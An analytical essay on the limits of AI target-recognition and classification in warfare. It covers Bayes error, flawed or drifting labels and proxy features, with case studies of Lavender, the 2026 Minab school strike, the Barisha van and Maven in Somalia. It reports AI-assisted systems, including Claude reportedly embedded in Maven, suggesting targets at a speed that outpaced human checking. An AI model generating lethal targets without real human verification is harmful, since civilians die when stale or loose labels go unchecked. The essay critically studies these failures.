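An old picture of a school can mislead. The ICRC's *Commentary on the Guidelines for Protecting Schools and Universities from Military Use* (2025) explains that the law presumes schools to be civilian, but that they can lose that status through military use. A picture from March showing army lorries in the playground is good evidence that soldiers were using the school then. But past use is not one of the treaty's four grounds, so once the soldiers have left, the attacker needs evidence that they are still using the building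 in some other way or intend to return.

Military advantage is harder still to judge from an image, because it depends partly on the attacker's plans. Suppose an army intends to send its tanks over a bridge on Thursday. Destroying the bridge on Wednesday would hurt its own advance. If its general decides to retreat instead, destroying the bridge may stop the enemy from following. The bridge and the enemy are the same in both cases, so no sensor pointed at them could detect the difference.

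Whether an image shows surrender depends largely on the sensor. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a standing person seen from above covers only about two pixels, too few to show whether his hands are up. A drone hovering nearby could show this clearly. But a still picture taken a few seconds before he surrendered would show a soldier who was then a lawful target, and a weapon already in flight might have no newer image.

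### The smallest possible error

When a picture leaves out the deciding fact, simple arithmetic gives the fewest errors that any classifier could make. Suppose 100 images show the same type of covered lorry, and nothing in them indicates the cargo. Seventy of the lorries are in military use, and 30 are carrying aid. A classifier that calls all of them military is wrong about 30. If it calls them all civilian, it is wrong about 70. If it guesses "military" at random 70 per cent of the time, it is wrong about 42 on average:

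0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42

The best rule that uses only the image therefore makes 30 errors. More data does not reduce that number. A sample of 100 lorries gives an estimated military share of 70 per cent, plus or minus about nine percentage points. A sample of a million shrinks that margin to about 0.09 percentage points, but the classifier still cannot tell which lorries are military.

In general, for images x and labels y, the smallest possible error rate is

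E* = Σₓ P(x) [1 − maxᵧ P(y|x)]

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. For each kind of image x, the best rule gives the most probable label, so it is wrong with probability 1 − maxᵧ P(y|x). The formula averages this probability over all kinds of image, weighted by how often each occurs.

Suppose half of all pictures show the covered lorries, 30 per cent show lorries towing guns, and 20 per cent show lorries unloading sacks at a bakery. The share in military use is 70 per cent for the covered lorries, 98 per cent for those towing guns and 5 per cent for those at the bakery. The minimum error is then

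0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.166

or 16.6 per cent. The covered lorries account for 15 of those 16.6 points, so an engineer who wanted to lower the minimum would need to find out more about them. A better network could not do it, and one that had memorised its training lorries would still be wrong about at least 30 of every 100 new covered lorries on average.

The rule with the fewest errors may be the wrong one to use, because the formula counts every error equally. When the classifier labels all 100 lorries military, its 30 errors are all aid lorries, and an army that acted on those labels would attack every one of them. Labelling all the lorries civilian produces 70 errors but spares the aid, and the treaty's presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt also supports that choice.

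### Commanders, and machines with more than a picture

A commander who had only those 100 pictures could not expect to make fewer than 30 errors either, and commanders have always had to decide with incomplete information. The law allows for this. Melzer says that attackers have to rely on information that is available in practice and that they can reasonably consider reliable. According to Just Security, the United States requires only a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. Since nobody requires certainty of an officer, it would be odd to require it of a machine.

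But the law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. An officer who is unsure about a lorry can keep a drone above it, telephone the aid agency or wait to see where it stops. A classifier that receives one picture and returns one label cannot do any of these things.

A larger system could do some of it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) describes targeting platforms that let planners choose which datasets to use. The platforms can also flag how old the data is and prompt further checks, including a look at newer satellite images, which would have clearly shown a school at Minab.

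Suppose such a system also receives the starting point of each of the 100 lorries. Of the 70 in military use, 63 came from an army depot, as did three of the 30 carrying aid. If the system labels only the lorries from the depot as military, it misclassifies those three aid lorries and the seven military lorries that started elsewhere. Its errors fall from 30 to 10, and the number of aid lorries it labels as military falls from 30 to three. In the formula, x now stands for everything the system receives, not just the picture. An extra source of information can never raise the minimum error, because the best rule could ignore it.

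This answers much of the objection to using machines, because a human with the same information would face the same limit. It does not show that a real system would reach the new minimum. The record of a lorry's starting point may be out of date, the enemy may start sending its lorries through an aid warehouse, and the network may learn a shortcut from the new source as easily as from an image. Some facts are also hard for anyone to obtain, such as whether the farmer has a role in an armed group.

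More information also cannot settle a disagreement about the law. Suppose a system has accurate data on the cargo and destination of 100 identical tanker lorries. Twenty are taking fuel to tanks at the front, 50 are carrying oil that an armed group will sell to pay for its war, and 30 are taking heating oil to villages. On the ICRC's reading of the treaty, 20 of the lorries are military objectives, assuming that destroying them would bring a definite advantage. On the American reading, 70 are, because it also counts the 50 carrying oil for sale.

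Their disagreement also determines what a classifier would learn from pictures alone. If the labellers follow the ICRC, the classifier makes the fewest errors by classifying every tanker as civilian, which misclassifies 20. Under the American reading, it does best by classifying them all as military, which misclassifies 30. The ICRC warns that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules would kill civilians faster and in greater numbers.

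## How labels carry definitions, mistakes and outdated judgements into training

Before anyone can label those 100 tankers, somebody has to choose between the ICRC's reading of the law and the American one. The labels can still depart from the chosen reading when an engineer turns it into instructions or when a labeller applies them. The same labels are then used both to train the network and to test it.

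### From a written definition to a test score

Suppose an army wants software that flags lorries in military use. Its lawyer defines these as lorries carrying troops, weapons or supplies for the enemy's forces. Labellers can't see the cargo in a picture, so an engineer tells them to mark a lorry as military if it is green, tows a gun or drives in a convoy. Unlike the lawyer's definition, these instructions cover a farmer's green lorry and miss a white one full of shells.

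A labeller who works through hundreds of pictures a day will sometimes press the wrong key or guess. Unless the engineers planned for more, the file stores only the label, such as "military", and not how sure the labeller was, what the instructions said, or when the label was true.

The held-out test pictures are labelled in the same way as the training pictures, so the test measures agreement with the labels, even where the labels are wrong. If a test set has 1,000 lorries, and 50 of them are green farm lorries that the labelling instructions wrongly class as military, a network that has learned to call green lorries military can score 100 per cent. A better network that recognises the farm lorries as civilian would score 95 per cent. Careless labelling mistakes distort the comparison less. If the 50 wrong labels were scattered at random, neither network could learn to reproduce them, and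 both would lose about five points.

### Judging facts and judging rules

Turning a rule into instructions seems harmless if the instructions list exactly the facts the rule depends on. If a block of flats bans large dogs, a dog that a labeller describes as large in a photograph should count as breaking the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's answers follow this logic.

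The researchers wrote four simple codes, each broken by any of three features, and collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In the paper's descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without being told about any code. The researchers counted a violation if a person answered yes to at least one. In the normative condition, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then said which features justified their answer. Twenty people in each condition judged each item, and nobody served in both conditions for the same code.

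People found more violations when they thought they were only reporting facts:

| Code | What breaks it | Extra "violation" answers in the descriptive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
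| Dogs in flats | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive look | 15–20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

A gap of 15 percentage points between the answers to two questions can reverse a stored label. If 12 of 20 people say that a dog is large, but only nine of 20 say that it breaks a rule against large dogs, a majority vote records a violation on the first question and none on the second.

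The two groups gave significantly different answers on 37.8 per cent of the individual meals but only 3.5 per cent of the individual comments. The researchers used the usual cut-off for significance, at which up to 5 per cent of items can differ significantly by chance, so the figure for comments would not be surprising even if the two questions were equivalent. The evidence for an effect on comments comes from the average over all 2,000 comments.

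Part of the gap might come from the way the researchers combined the answers. A person who wrongly ticks each of three absent features 10 per cent of the time will produce a false violation 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). But this can't explain the whole gap, because for 11 of the 12 features, people in the descriptive condition were also more likely to report the individual feature. To test other explanations, the researchers told a third group the purpose before it judged the features, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Its answers still differed from those of the normative group. Asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

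Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether someone has broken a rule. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small error, but ruling that it can't live in a building that bans large dogs may harm its owner. People may therefore want more evidence to say that the rule was broken than to say that the dog is large, even when the rule and the factual question use the same words.

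For each code, the researchers trained one set of models on the descriptive answers and another on the normative ones, then tested both on normative answers to items left out of training. The models trained on descriptive answers were less accurate and reported more violations where people saw none. Using descriptive answers reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For online comments, switching to normative labels improved a small language model's performance by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model but keeping the descriptive labels improved performance by 2.1 per cent. This last comparison is less certain than the other results because the comment models varied a good deal from one training run to the next.

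The experiment shows that the two ways of labelling are not interchangeable, which matters to anyone who buys cheap factual labels to automate a judgement. It doesn't prove that the normative answers are right, because a model will naturally do better on the kind of label it was trained on. The descriptive models would presumably have done better if the researchers had tested on descriptive labels. The paper also leaves open whether people should establish the facts first and then apply the rule.

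In the paper's closest thing to a replication, which used a large existing collection of online comments, models trained on descriptive labels again predicted more violations. The paper leaves tests on experts to later work. The rules were invented, the stakes were low, and the researchers had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the size of the gap can't be carried over to military targeting. The direction might change too, because a crowd worker who is unsure about a dog lets the owner keep it, while an officer who is unsure about a lorry approaching a checkpoint may fear for the soldiers there and approve an attack. If the direction held, asking labellers "is this lorry carrying military stores?" would yield more targets than asking them "may we attack this lorry?"

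### What disagreement among labellers reveals

A vote of 11 to nine and a vote of 20 to none can produce the same label, which hides useful information about how much the labellers disagreed. Balagopalan and colleagues called an item contentious if at least 20 per cent of the descriptive answers went against the majority. Among contentious meals, the share with significantly different answers in the two conditions rose from 38 to 63 per cent. Disagreement about the facts therefore helped to identify the pictures for which the wording of the question mattered most.

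Such a split is visible only when several people label each item, and the paper points out that many widely used collections have only a handful of labels per item. Suppose 60 per cent of competent labellers would call a certain vehicle military and 40 per cent would not. A single labeller gives the minority answer 40 per cent of the time. With three labellers and a majority vote, the minority answer still wins 35 per cent of the time. All three agree in 28 per cent of cases, which makes a contested vehicle look like a clear one.

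Labellers disagree for different reasons, and an engineer can find out which one applies. If the same labeller gives a different answer to the same picture a week later, the cause is probably carelessness or guessing. If labellers agree once they see a second photograph, the first one lacked information. If they know all the facts about a tanker lorry and still disagree about whether it is a legitimate target, with each person answering consistently, they are using different definitions. Discarding the minority's answers is reasonable when they are careless slips, but in the tanker case it decides a legal dispute by majority vote.

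Tighter guidelines can remove the split between labellers. Röttger and colleagues, whose 2022 work Balagopalan's paper discusses, distinguish projects that invite labellers to express their own beliefs from projects that hold everyone to one detailed policy. An army would have good reason to choose the second kind, because its soldiers are supposed to follow one set of rules. But if the guidelines classify every tanker as military, 20 labellers who follow them will agree on every tanker. Their agreement shows that they understood the guidelines, but not whether the guidelines state the law correctly.

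### When the definition changes

Definition drift is a change in what a label covers while the word stays the same. Take 1,000 people in a district where an armed group operates. Under a narrow definition, 40 of them are members of the group who fight. Under a broad one, 100 are members, because it adds 60 police officers, clerks and relief workers on the group's payroll. Engineers train a model on the broad labels, and it reproduces them perfectly:

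| | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| People the model flags | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 people | 100% | 94% |

The model scores 100 per cent on its own test, yet 60 of the 100 people it flags are not members under the narrow definition. Even a test that used the narrow labels might not alarm anyone who looked only at accuracy, which would still be 94 per cent because the model correctly leaves out the 900 people whom nobody would call members.

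A stricter threshold for flagging people is a poor remedy. The training labels marked both clerks and fighters as correct answers, so the model may score a clerk as highly as a fighter. Raising the threshold could exclude fighters while still flagging clerks.

The definition can also drift in the middle of a project. Say the labellers work through 1,000 people in January with the narrow definition and 1,000 similar people in June with the broad one. The combined set contains 120 police officers, clerks and relief workers, half of them labelled as members and half not, with nothing in the data to explain why. The model can do no better than give each of them a score of about 0.5. Whoever sets the threshold just above or just below 0.5 then decides whether the whole group is classified as members, perhaps without knowing that their status was ever disputed.

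The best-known real case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza, although it was not automatic target recognition and its inputs were not mainly imagery. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They described software that had learned from the data of people already labelled as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It used surveillance data, such as phone records and chat group membership, to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

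One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained the system, said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not regard as militants. Another source said that the number of people marked, which peaked at 37,000, kept changing with the army's definition of an operative. When the definition widened, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence staff, as expected from the invented example.

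The officers also said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and approved wide use of its lists. If that rate held for all 37,000, some 3,700 people had no such affiliation. But affiliation with Hamas is broader than fighting for it, so the number of errors could be much higher under the ICRC's test of a continuous combat function. The check can't show how much higher, because it measured only affiliation.

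The army rejected this account and said that it does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own orders. If analysts did this, they would catch many people whom a loose label had wrongly included. But Abraham's sources said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, chiefly to confirm that the person was male. The army has not published the training data or the results of its checks, so outsiders can't tell which description is accurate. The claim about loose labels comes from very few anonymous sources, although at least one of them was well placed to know.

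### The school in Minab

A label that was correct when it was made can also become wrong because the thing it describes has changed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. By 2016 it was separate from the base, but the United States still listed it as a military facility.

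An American analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. The tool had no link to the official database from which the US military develops its targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

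The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Old entries were also a known problem, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

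The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, roughly three years after the school was separated from the base and around the time the analyst saw the changes. Outdated imagery may therefore be only part of the explanation, because the old imagery may already have contained evidence that the label was wrong. Someone would have had to question the label to find it.

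Target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

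Iranian officials put the death toll at 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, CNN). Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Other reports give totals from 150 to 175 (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School*).

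### Two inquiries

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd. The Lamerd strike, on the same day as the one in Minab, hit a sports centre and a residential area and killed 22 civilians. The mission used satellite images, video and dozens of interviews. Iran did not let the investigators in and answered about a quarter of their requests for information. The same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity. According to Shalev, the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible.

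Sources told CNN that outdated intelligence led the US military to hit the school by accident while attacking the naval base next to it. UN investigators say that US forces acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a person can be reckless about whether a building is a school without knowing that it is one.

The Pentagon's own investigation began in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that it had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In mid-October Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months,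 and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (cited in Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

### What part AI played

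Nobody has shown that an image classifier caused the strike on the school, and no report describes one labelling a picture of the school as a naval building. The school was already misidentified in the database, and that entry would have been just as wrong if the planners had worked on paper.

AI may have contributed in some other way. The Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Earlier reports cited by The Decoder say that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was embedded in the platform and suggested about that many targets on the first day. In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unpublished investigation, listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan, writing for a partisan newsletter, went further than this list and claimed in the headline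 that the Pentagon blamed AI. The AI Incident Database's *Iranian schoolchildren* more cautiously describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly" implicated.

Over-reliance is a fault in how people use software, and it can happen even when the software works as designed. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do. Palantir, which makes the Maven platform, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

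The platform's records might show whether the software proposed the school or a planner chose it, whether the screen displayed the age of the entry and the image, and how long anyone looked. If the software proposed the school because of its entry in MIDB, it passed on an outdated label. If a planner picked the school from an old list before the war, AI may have contributed only by making the day so busy that nobody checked.

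No report says that engineers trained a recognition network on MIDB, but if they did, every outdated entry would become a wrong training label. Suppose all 1,000 entries in a list of military sites are correct at first, and each year 2 per cent of the sites still in military use become civilian without anyone updating the list. After seven years, 132 of the entries would be wrong.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards. An army that struck 50 sites a day from that invented list would probably hit about seven civilian sites on the first day. If it discovered even one mistake that evening, it could stop and check the remaining 950 entries.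 An army that struck all 1,000 sites within 24 hours would have hit all 132 civilian ones by then.

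## Features that stand in for a person's or vehicle's status

Even if an army corrected every outdated entry in its records and had lawyers label each training picture with the right legal status, the classifier would still receive only the pictures. Status often depends on things they don't show, such as a lorry's cargo or a man's role in an armed group. To do better than guessing, the classifier has to use a proxy, an observable trait that stands in for a status nobody can observe. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites raised arms as a proxy for surrender.

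Proxies get into a system in two ways. A programmer can choose one and write it into a target profile, the list of traits the system looks for. A network can also learn one in training without anyone choosing it, because using it lowers the loss. Deleting a person's sex from the data doesn't prevent this, since height, gait and clothing carry much of the same information.

### What a classifier can see instead

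Take again a district of 1,000 people, 40 of whom fight for an armed group. Suppose all 40 are men aged 16 to 45, and the district has 250 men in that age range. A random resident has a 4 per cent chance of being a fighter, and a random man of that age has a 16 per cent chance. Being a man of that age is therefore an informative proxy, so training will give it some weight. But a system that flagged every man of that age would be wrong about 210 of the 250.

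Other proxies have the same mixture of use and danger:

| Proxy | How it enters the data | When it is informative | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Height, build and gait in close-up video, or entries in a database | The armed group recruits almost only young men | Most young men are civilians, and some fighters are women |
| Clothing | Colour and outline | Fighters wear uniforms | Fighters dress as civilians, or civilians wear army surplus |
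| Carried objects | A shape in the hands or on the shoulder | Civilians hardly ever carry the object, such as a mortar tube | Hunters carry rifles, and a tool can look like a rifle from above |
| Vehicle type | The object class that the recogniser reports | The vehicle is a tank | Fighters and farmers drive the same pickup |
| Movement | Tracks across many frames of video | A lorry stops again and again at a gun position | Everyone on the road moves the same way |
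| Nearness to a known site | Map coordinates, or buildings in the picture | The site is active and few civilians go there | Neighbours and cleaners are there too, or the army has moved out |
| Time of day | A time stamp, shadows or heat | Civilians know about a curfew and keep to it | People work late, or travel at night because the days are dangerous |
| Where the sensor looked | Every image comes from a place that somebody chose to watch | Good intelligence guided the choice | The choice rested on the suspicion that the classifier is supposed to test |

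At a SIPRI workshop in February 2025, 15 experts worked through hypothetical cases. Many of their concerns were about habits whose meaning varies from place to place. Men moving in a group with rifles may be an armed unit, a hunting party or guests at a religious festival. Intelligence software can use proxies that no camera records, such as prepaid phone cards, but Bruun and Bo (2025) point out in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that migrant workers also use these cards a lot.

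Movement is a poor guide to the intentions of people with some disabilities. Someone who can't hear or understand an order may not respond to it, and a system might classify the lack of response as hostile. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to 30 per cent in a conflict, so a system that learned normal behaviour from pre-war footage may make more of these mistakes as the war goes on.

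A proxy can also miss civilians. If planners use phone activity to estimate how many civilians are near a target, they will not count people who have no phone. Similarly, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) write in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* that software that has learned to recognise protected buildings from Western churches may not recognise a place of worship built in another style.

For buildings, the workshop compared weapons stores, which are military by nature, with temporary command centres, which are military only by use. The imagined weapon recognised both by shape, layout and materials. The experts thought the command centres more likely to cause mistakes, because their status depends on what people are doing there, and a system might misidentify worshippers arriving at a building as soldiers.

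### Why hiding the background doesn't settle the matter

The networks that recognised tanks by the grass around them were using a spurious feature. If the collectors had photographed every vehicle on many patches of ground, the link between grass and label would have vanished. Nearness to a base is different because, even in photographs taken at random across a country at war, lorries beside army bases would probably still be carrying army supplies more often than the rest.

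An engineer can cover the base with a black square and measure how far accuracy falls. This shows how much the classifier relies on the base, but not whether it should. In the earlier example of 100 covered lorries, knowing which ones had started from an army depot cut the errors from 30 to 10, and hiding the depot would raise them to 30 again.

But three of the remaining errors are aid lorries that started from the depot. Whenever an aid agency loads there, the system will label its lorry as military, and the driver may not know why. The rule is better on average, but it is predictably wrong about particular people. Whether an army may accept that is a legal and moral question that measuring the classifier more accurately would not answer.

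Under the treaty, location is one of the grounds for treating a bridge as a military objective, so a classifier that uses a bridge's location may be using part of the definition. A person's location can only be a proxy for their status, because a civilian who stands beside a base is still a civilian. Some of the experts SIPRI consulted thought that very general target profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person or object in context. Others thought that the law leaves armies wide discretion. SIPRI thinks this discretion doesn't cover an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable, systematic errors.

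An enemy can also deliberately make the proxy unreliable. If it learns that the software uses the depot to identify targets, it can load its shells at a vegetable market instead. The software will then miss vehicles carrying shells and may mark vehicles carrying vegetables as targets.

### Criminals' faces

Research on faces shows how easily people can mistake a spurious feature for evidence of a person's status. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang reported that a neural network could tell criminals from other people by their faces with 89.5 per cent accuracy. They had used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men. According to their critics, whom they answer in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), 730 of the photographs showed criminals, including 330 wanted suspects. A classifier that labelled every man innocent would therefore have been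 right 61 per cent of the time.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, objected that the criminals' photographs came from police and public security departments while the other men's came from the internet. Any consistent difference between those sources would separate the groups perfectly, whatever the faces looked like. A later study by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97 per cent accuracy, had the same flaw. Its pictures of criminals were scanned prints of police mugshots, and its pictures of non-criminals were ordinary photographs from five other collections.

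Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 mugshots and 1,721 faces from a public collection, and trained a simple classifier on 60 per cent of the pictures to tell the two groups apart. It sorted the other 40 per cent with 95.9 per cent accuracy. They then gave it 689 faces from a third collection. They expected hardly any of these people to have convictions, but the classifier labelled 63 per cent of them criminal.

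The experiment shows that a difference between sources is enough to produce such a score, but it used different pictures and a different program, so it does not show that this is how Wu and Zhang got theirs. Wu and Zhang cropped their photographs to the face and say they took steps against differences in cameras and file compression. When they gave the faces random labels, their classifiers could no longer separate the two groups, which they offered as evidence that the classifiers had not simply memorised the pictures. But random labels are also unrelated to the source of a photograph, so a classifier that had been recognising the source would also fail to separate the randomly labelled groups.

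Wu and Zhang conceded that they had not been able to control for social class, and expected their accuracy to fall if they did. Class would be a proxy that might correlate with convictions across the population, because poverty leads some people to crime or because police and courts treat poor people more harshly. A classifier that detected poverty could therefore pass a test on carefully collected photographs and still be useless for deciding whether a particular man had broken the law.

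Bowyer and colleagues also questioned what the label "criminal" could mean by imagining five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Changing the label partway through assumes that the plan, the act or the verdict altered his face, while labelling all five "criminal" assumes that people are born criminals. The label also depends on where the man lives, since some American states have decriminalised marijuana and others have not.

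They conclude that every attempt at such an algorithm is "necessarily doomed to fail". That is too strong a response to a claim of only a weak statistical link in one country at one time, but it is right about a program meant to identify which individuals are criminals. The argument also applies to a lorry that carries shells on Monday and flour on Tuesday.

Bowyer and colleagues suggested a fairer experiment for anyone still unconvinced, using pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. A military equivalent would use pictures of the same lorries on the same road, taken on days when an army was using them and days when it was not. If the classifier's accuracy fell sharply on these pictures, its original score must have come from something other than the lorries' current use.

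### The van at Barisha

Maven detected a van at Barisha on 26 October 2019, the night US special forces raided the nearby compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi (Shabibi, 2026, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*). The attack on the van killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maimed their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says that all three worked at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home.

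The Pentagon's internal review shows which proxies the troops used. NPR obtained a redacted copy by suing and describes it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). The van approached an intersection where US forces had just fought combatants, then turned towards the compound, with American troops 344 metres ahead. An aircraft fired warning shots across the road, and the van kept going. After the first strike, a pilot thought he saw secondary explosions, a sign of weapons on board. The men ran from the van, and US forces fired on them again.

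Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. The shortest way to Barakat's village ran through Barisha. The warning shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 24 kilometres an hour, that gave the driver only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The review could not establish what the apparent explosion was, and NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) notes that the military found no weapons.

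Several signs that point the same way can be weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause. Suppose one vehicle in 50 on such a road belongs to fighters, and four signs are each three times as common among fighters as among civilians. If the signs were independent, seeing all four would raise the probability that a vehicle belongs to fighters from 2 to 62 per cent. But a vehicle may be out at night, pass the intersection, head for the compound and come close to the troops simply because its passenger lives further along the road. The four signs would then provide little more evidence than one, and the probability would rise only to about 6 per cent.

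The Pentagon maintains that the men were enemy combatants who showed hostile intent. It never contacted Barakat, and Central Command found no record of the intelligence annex its analyst had recommended. The Zomia Center, an organisation that helps victims of military strikes, has receipts showing Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before. The receipts don't prove what he was doing that night, but they are better evidence than anything the military has made public. The reviewers also complained that photographs of the wreck lacked metadata, the embedded record of time and place. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* points out that most social media services delete it automatically.

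Maven's output appears to have been correct. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Manson compared early detection tools to a film scene in which the words "motorbike, vehicle, basket" pop up on the screen. According to published accounts, the software found a vehicle and people inferred its status. The software still affected the outcome by drawing attention to a van that people might otherwise have noticed later or not at all. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but has never released the results.

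If an engineer later built a training set from the military's records, it would probably include the van, labelled "enemy". A network could then learn from this example to treat vans approaching at night as hostile.

The military made a similar claim after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, citing a secondary explosion as proof of a hidden cargo, and later admitted that the claim was wrong. According to the news site Common Dreams, the strike killed Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

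### Counting men as combatants

Age and sex can decide a person's recorded status even after death. The Intercept (2019), citing a military document and a former special operations commander, reported that US Africa Command might be counting all military-age males killed in air strikes, including civilians, as combatants. It added that this had long been standard practice in Afghanistan. The evidence for Somalia is suggestive but doesn't establish a written rule.

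Such a rule would corrupt the statistics and any labels that engineers took from them. If strikes killed 60 fighters, 20 civilian men of military age and 20 women, children and old men, the rule would count 80 of the 100 dead as combatants, and the strikes would look more accurate than they were. A classifier that learned from those records to call every man of military age a combatant would be wrong about a quarter of those men, and a test that used the same labels would not reveal the error.

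Several studies of military AI raise this concern. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that facial recognition could make men "hyper-visible as targets" whatever their actual status, and the Global Observatory makes the same point about autonomous weapons. Neither documents a recognition system that has done this. The reported practice in Afghanistan did not require AI.

### Somalia before and after Maven

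Shabibi's investigation in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven in December 2017, is the broadest attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians. It compared the two years before and after that date, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The first three rows below come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last is derived from them.

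| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in harmful strikes from one in seven (roughly nine of 64) to one in five (a little over 30 of 153) is also weak evidence by itself, because a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

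At about the same time, in March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2020). That removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt noncombatants. Bot Mutiny adds that lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules alone could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike. Maven may also have contributed, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

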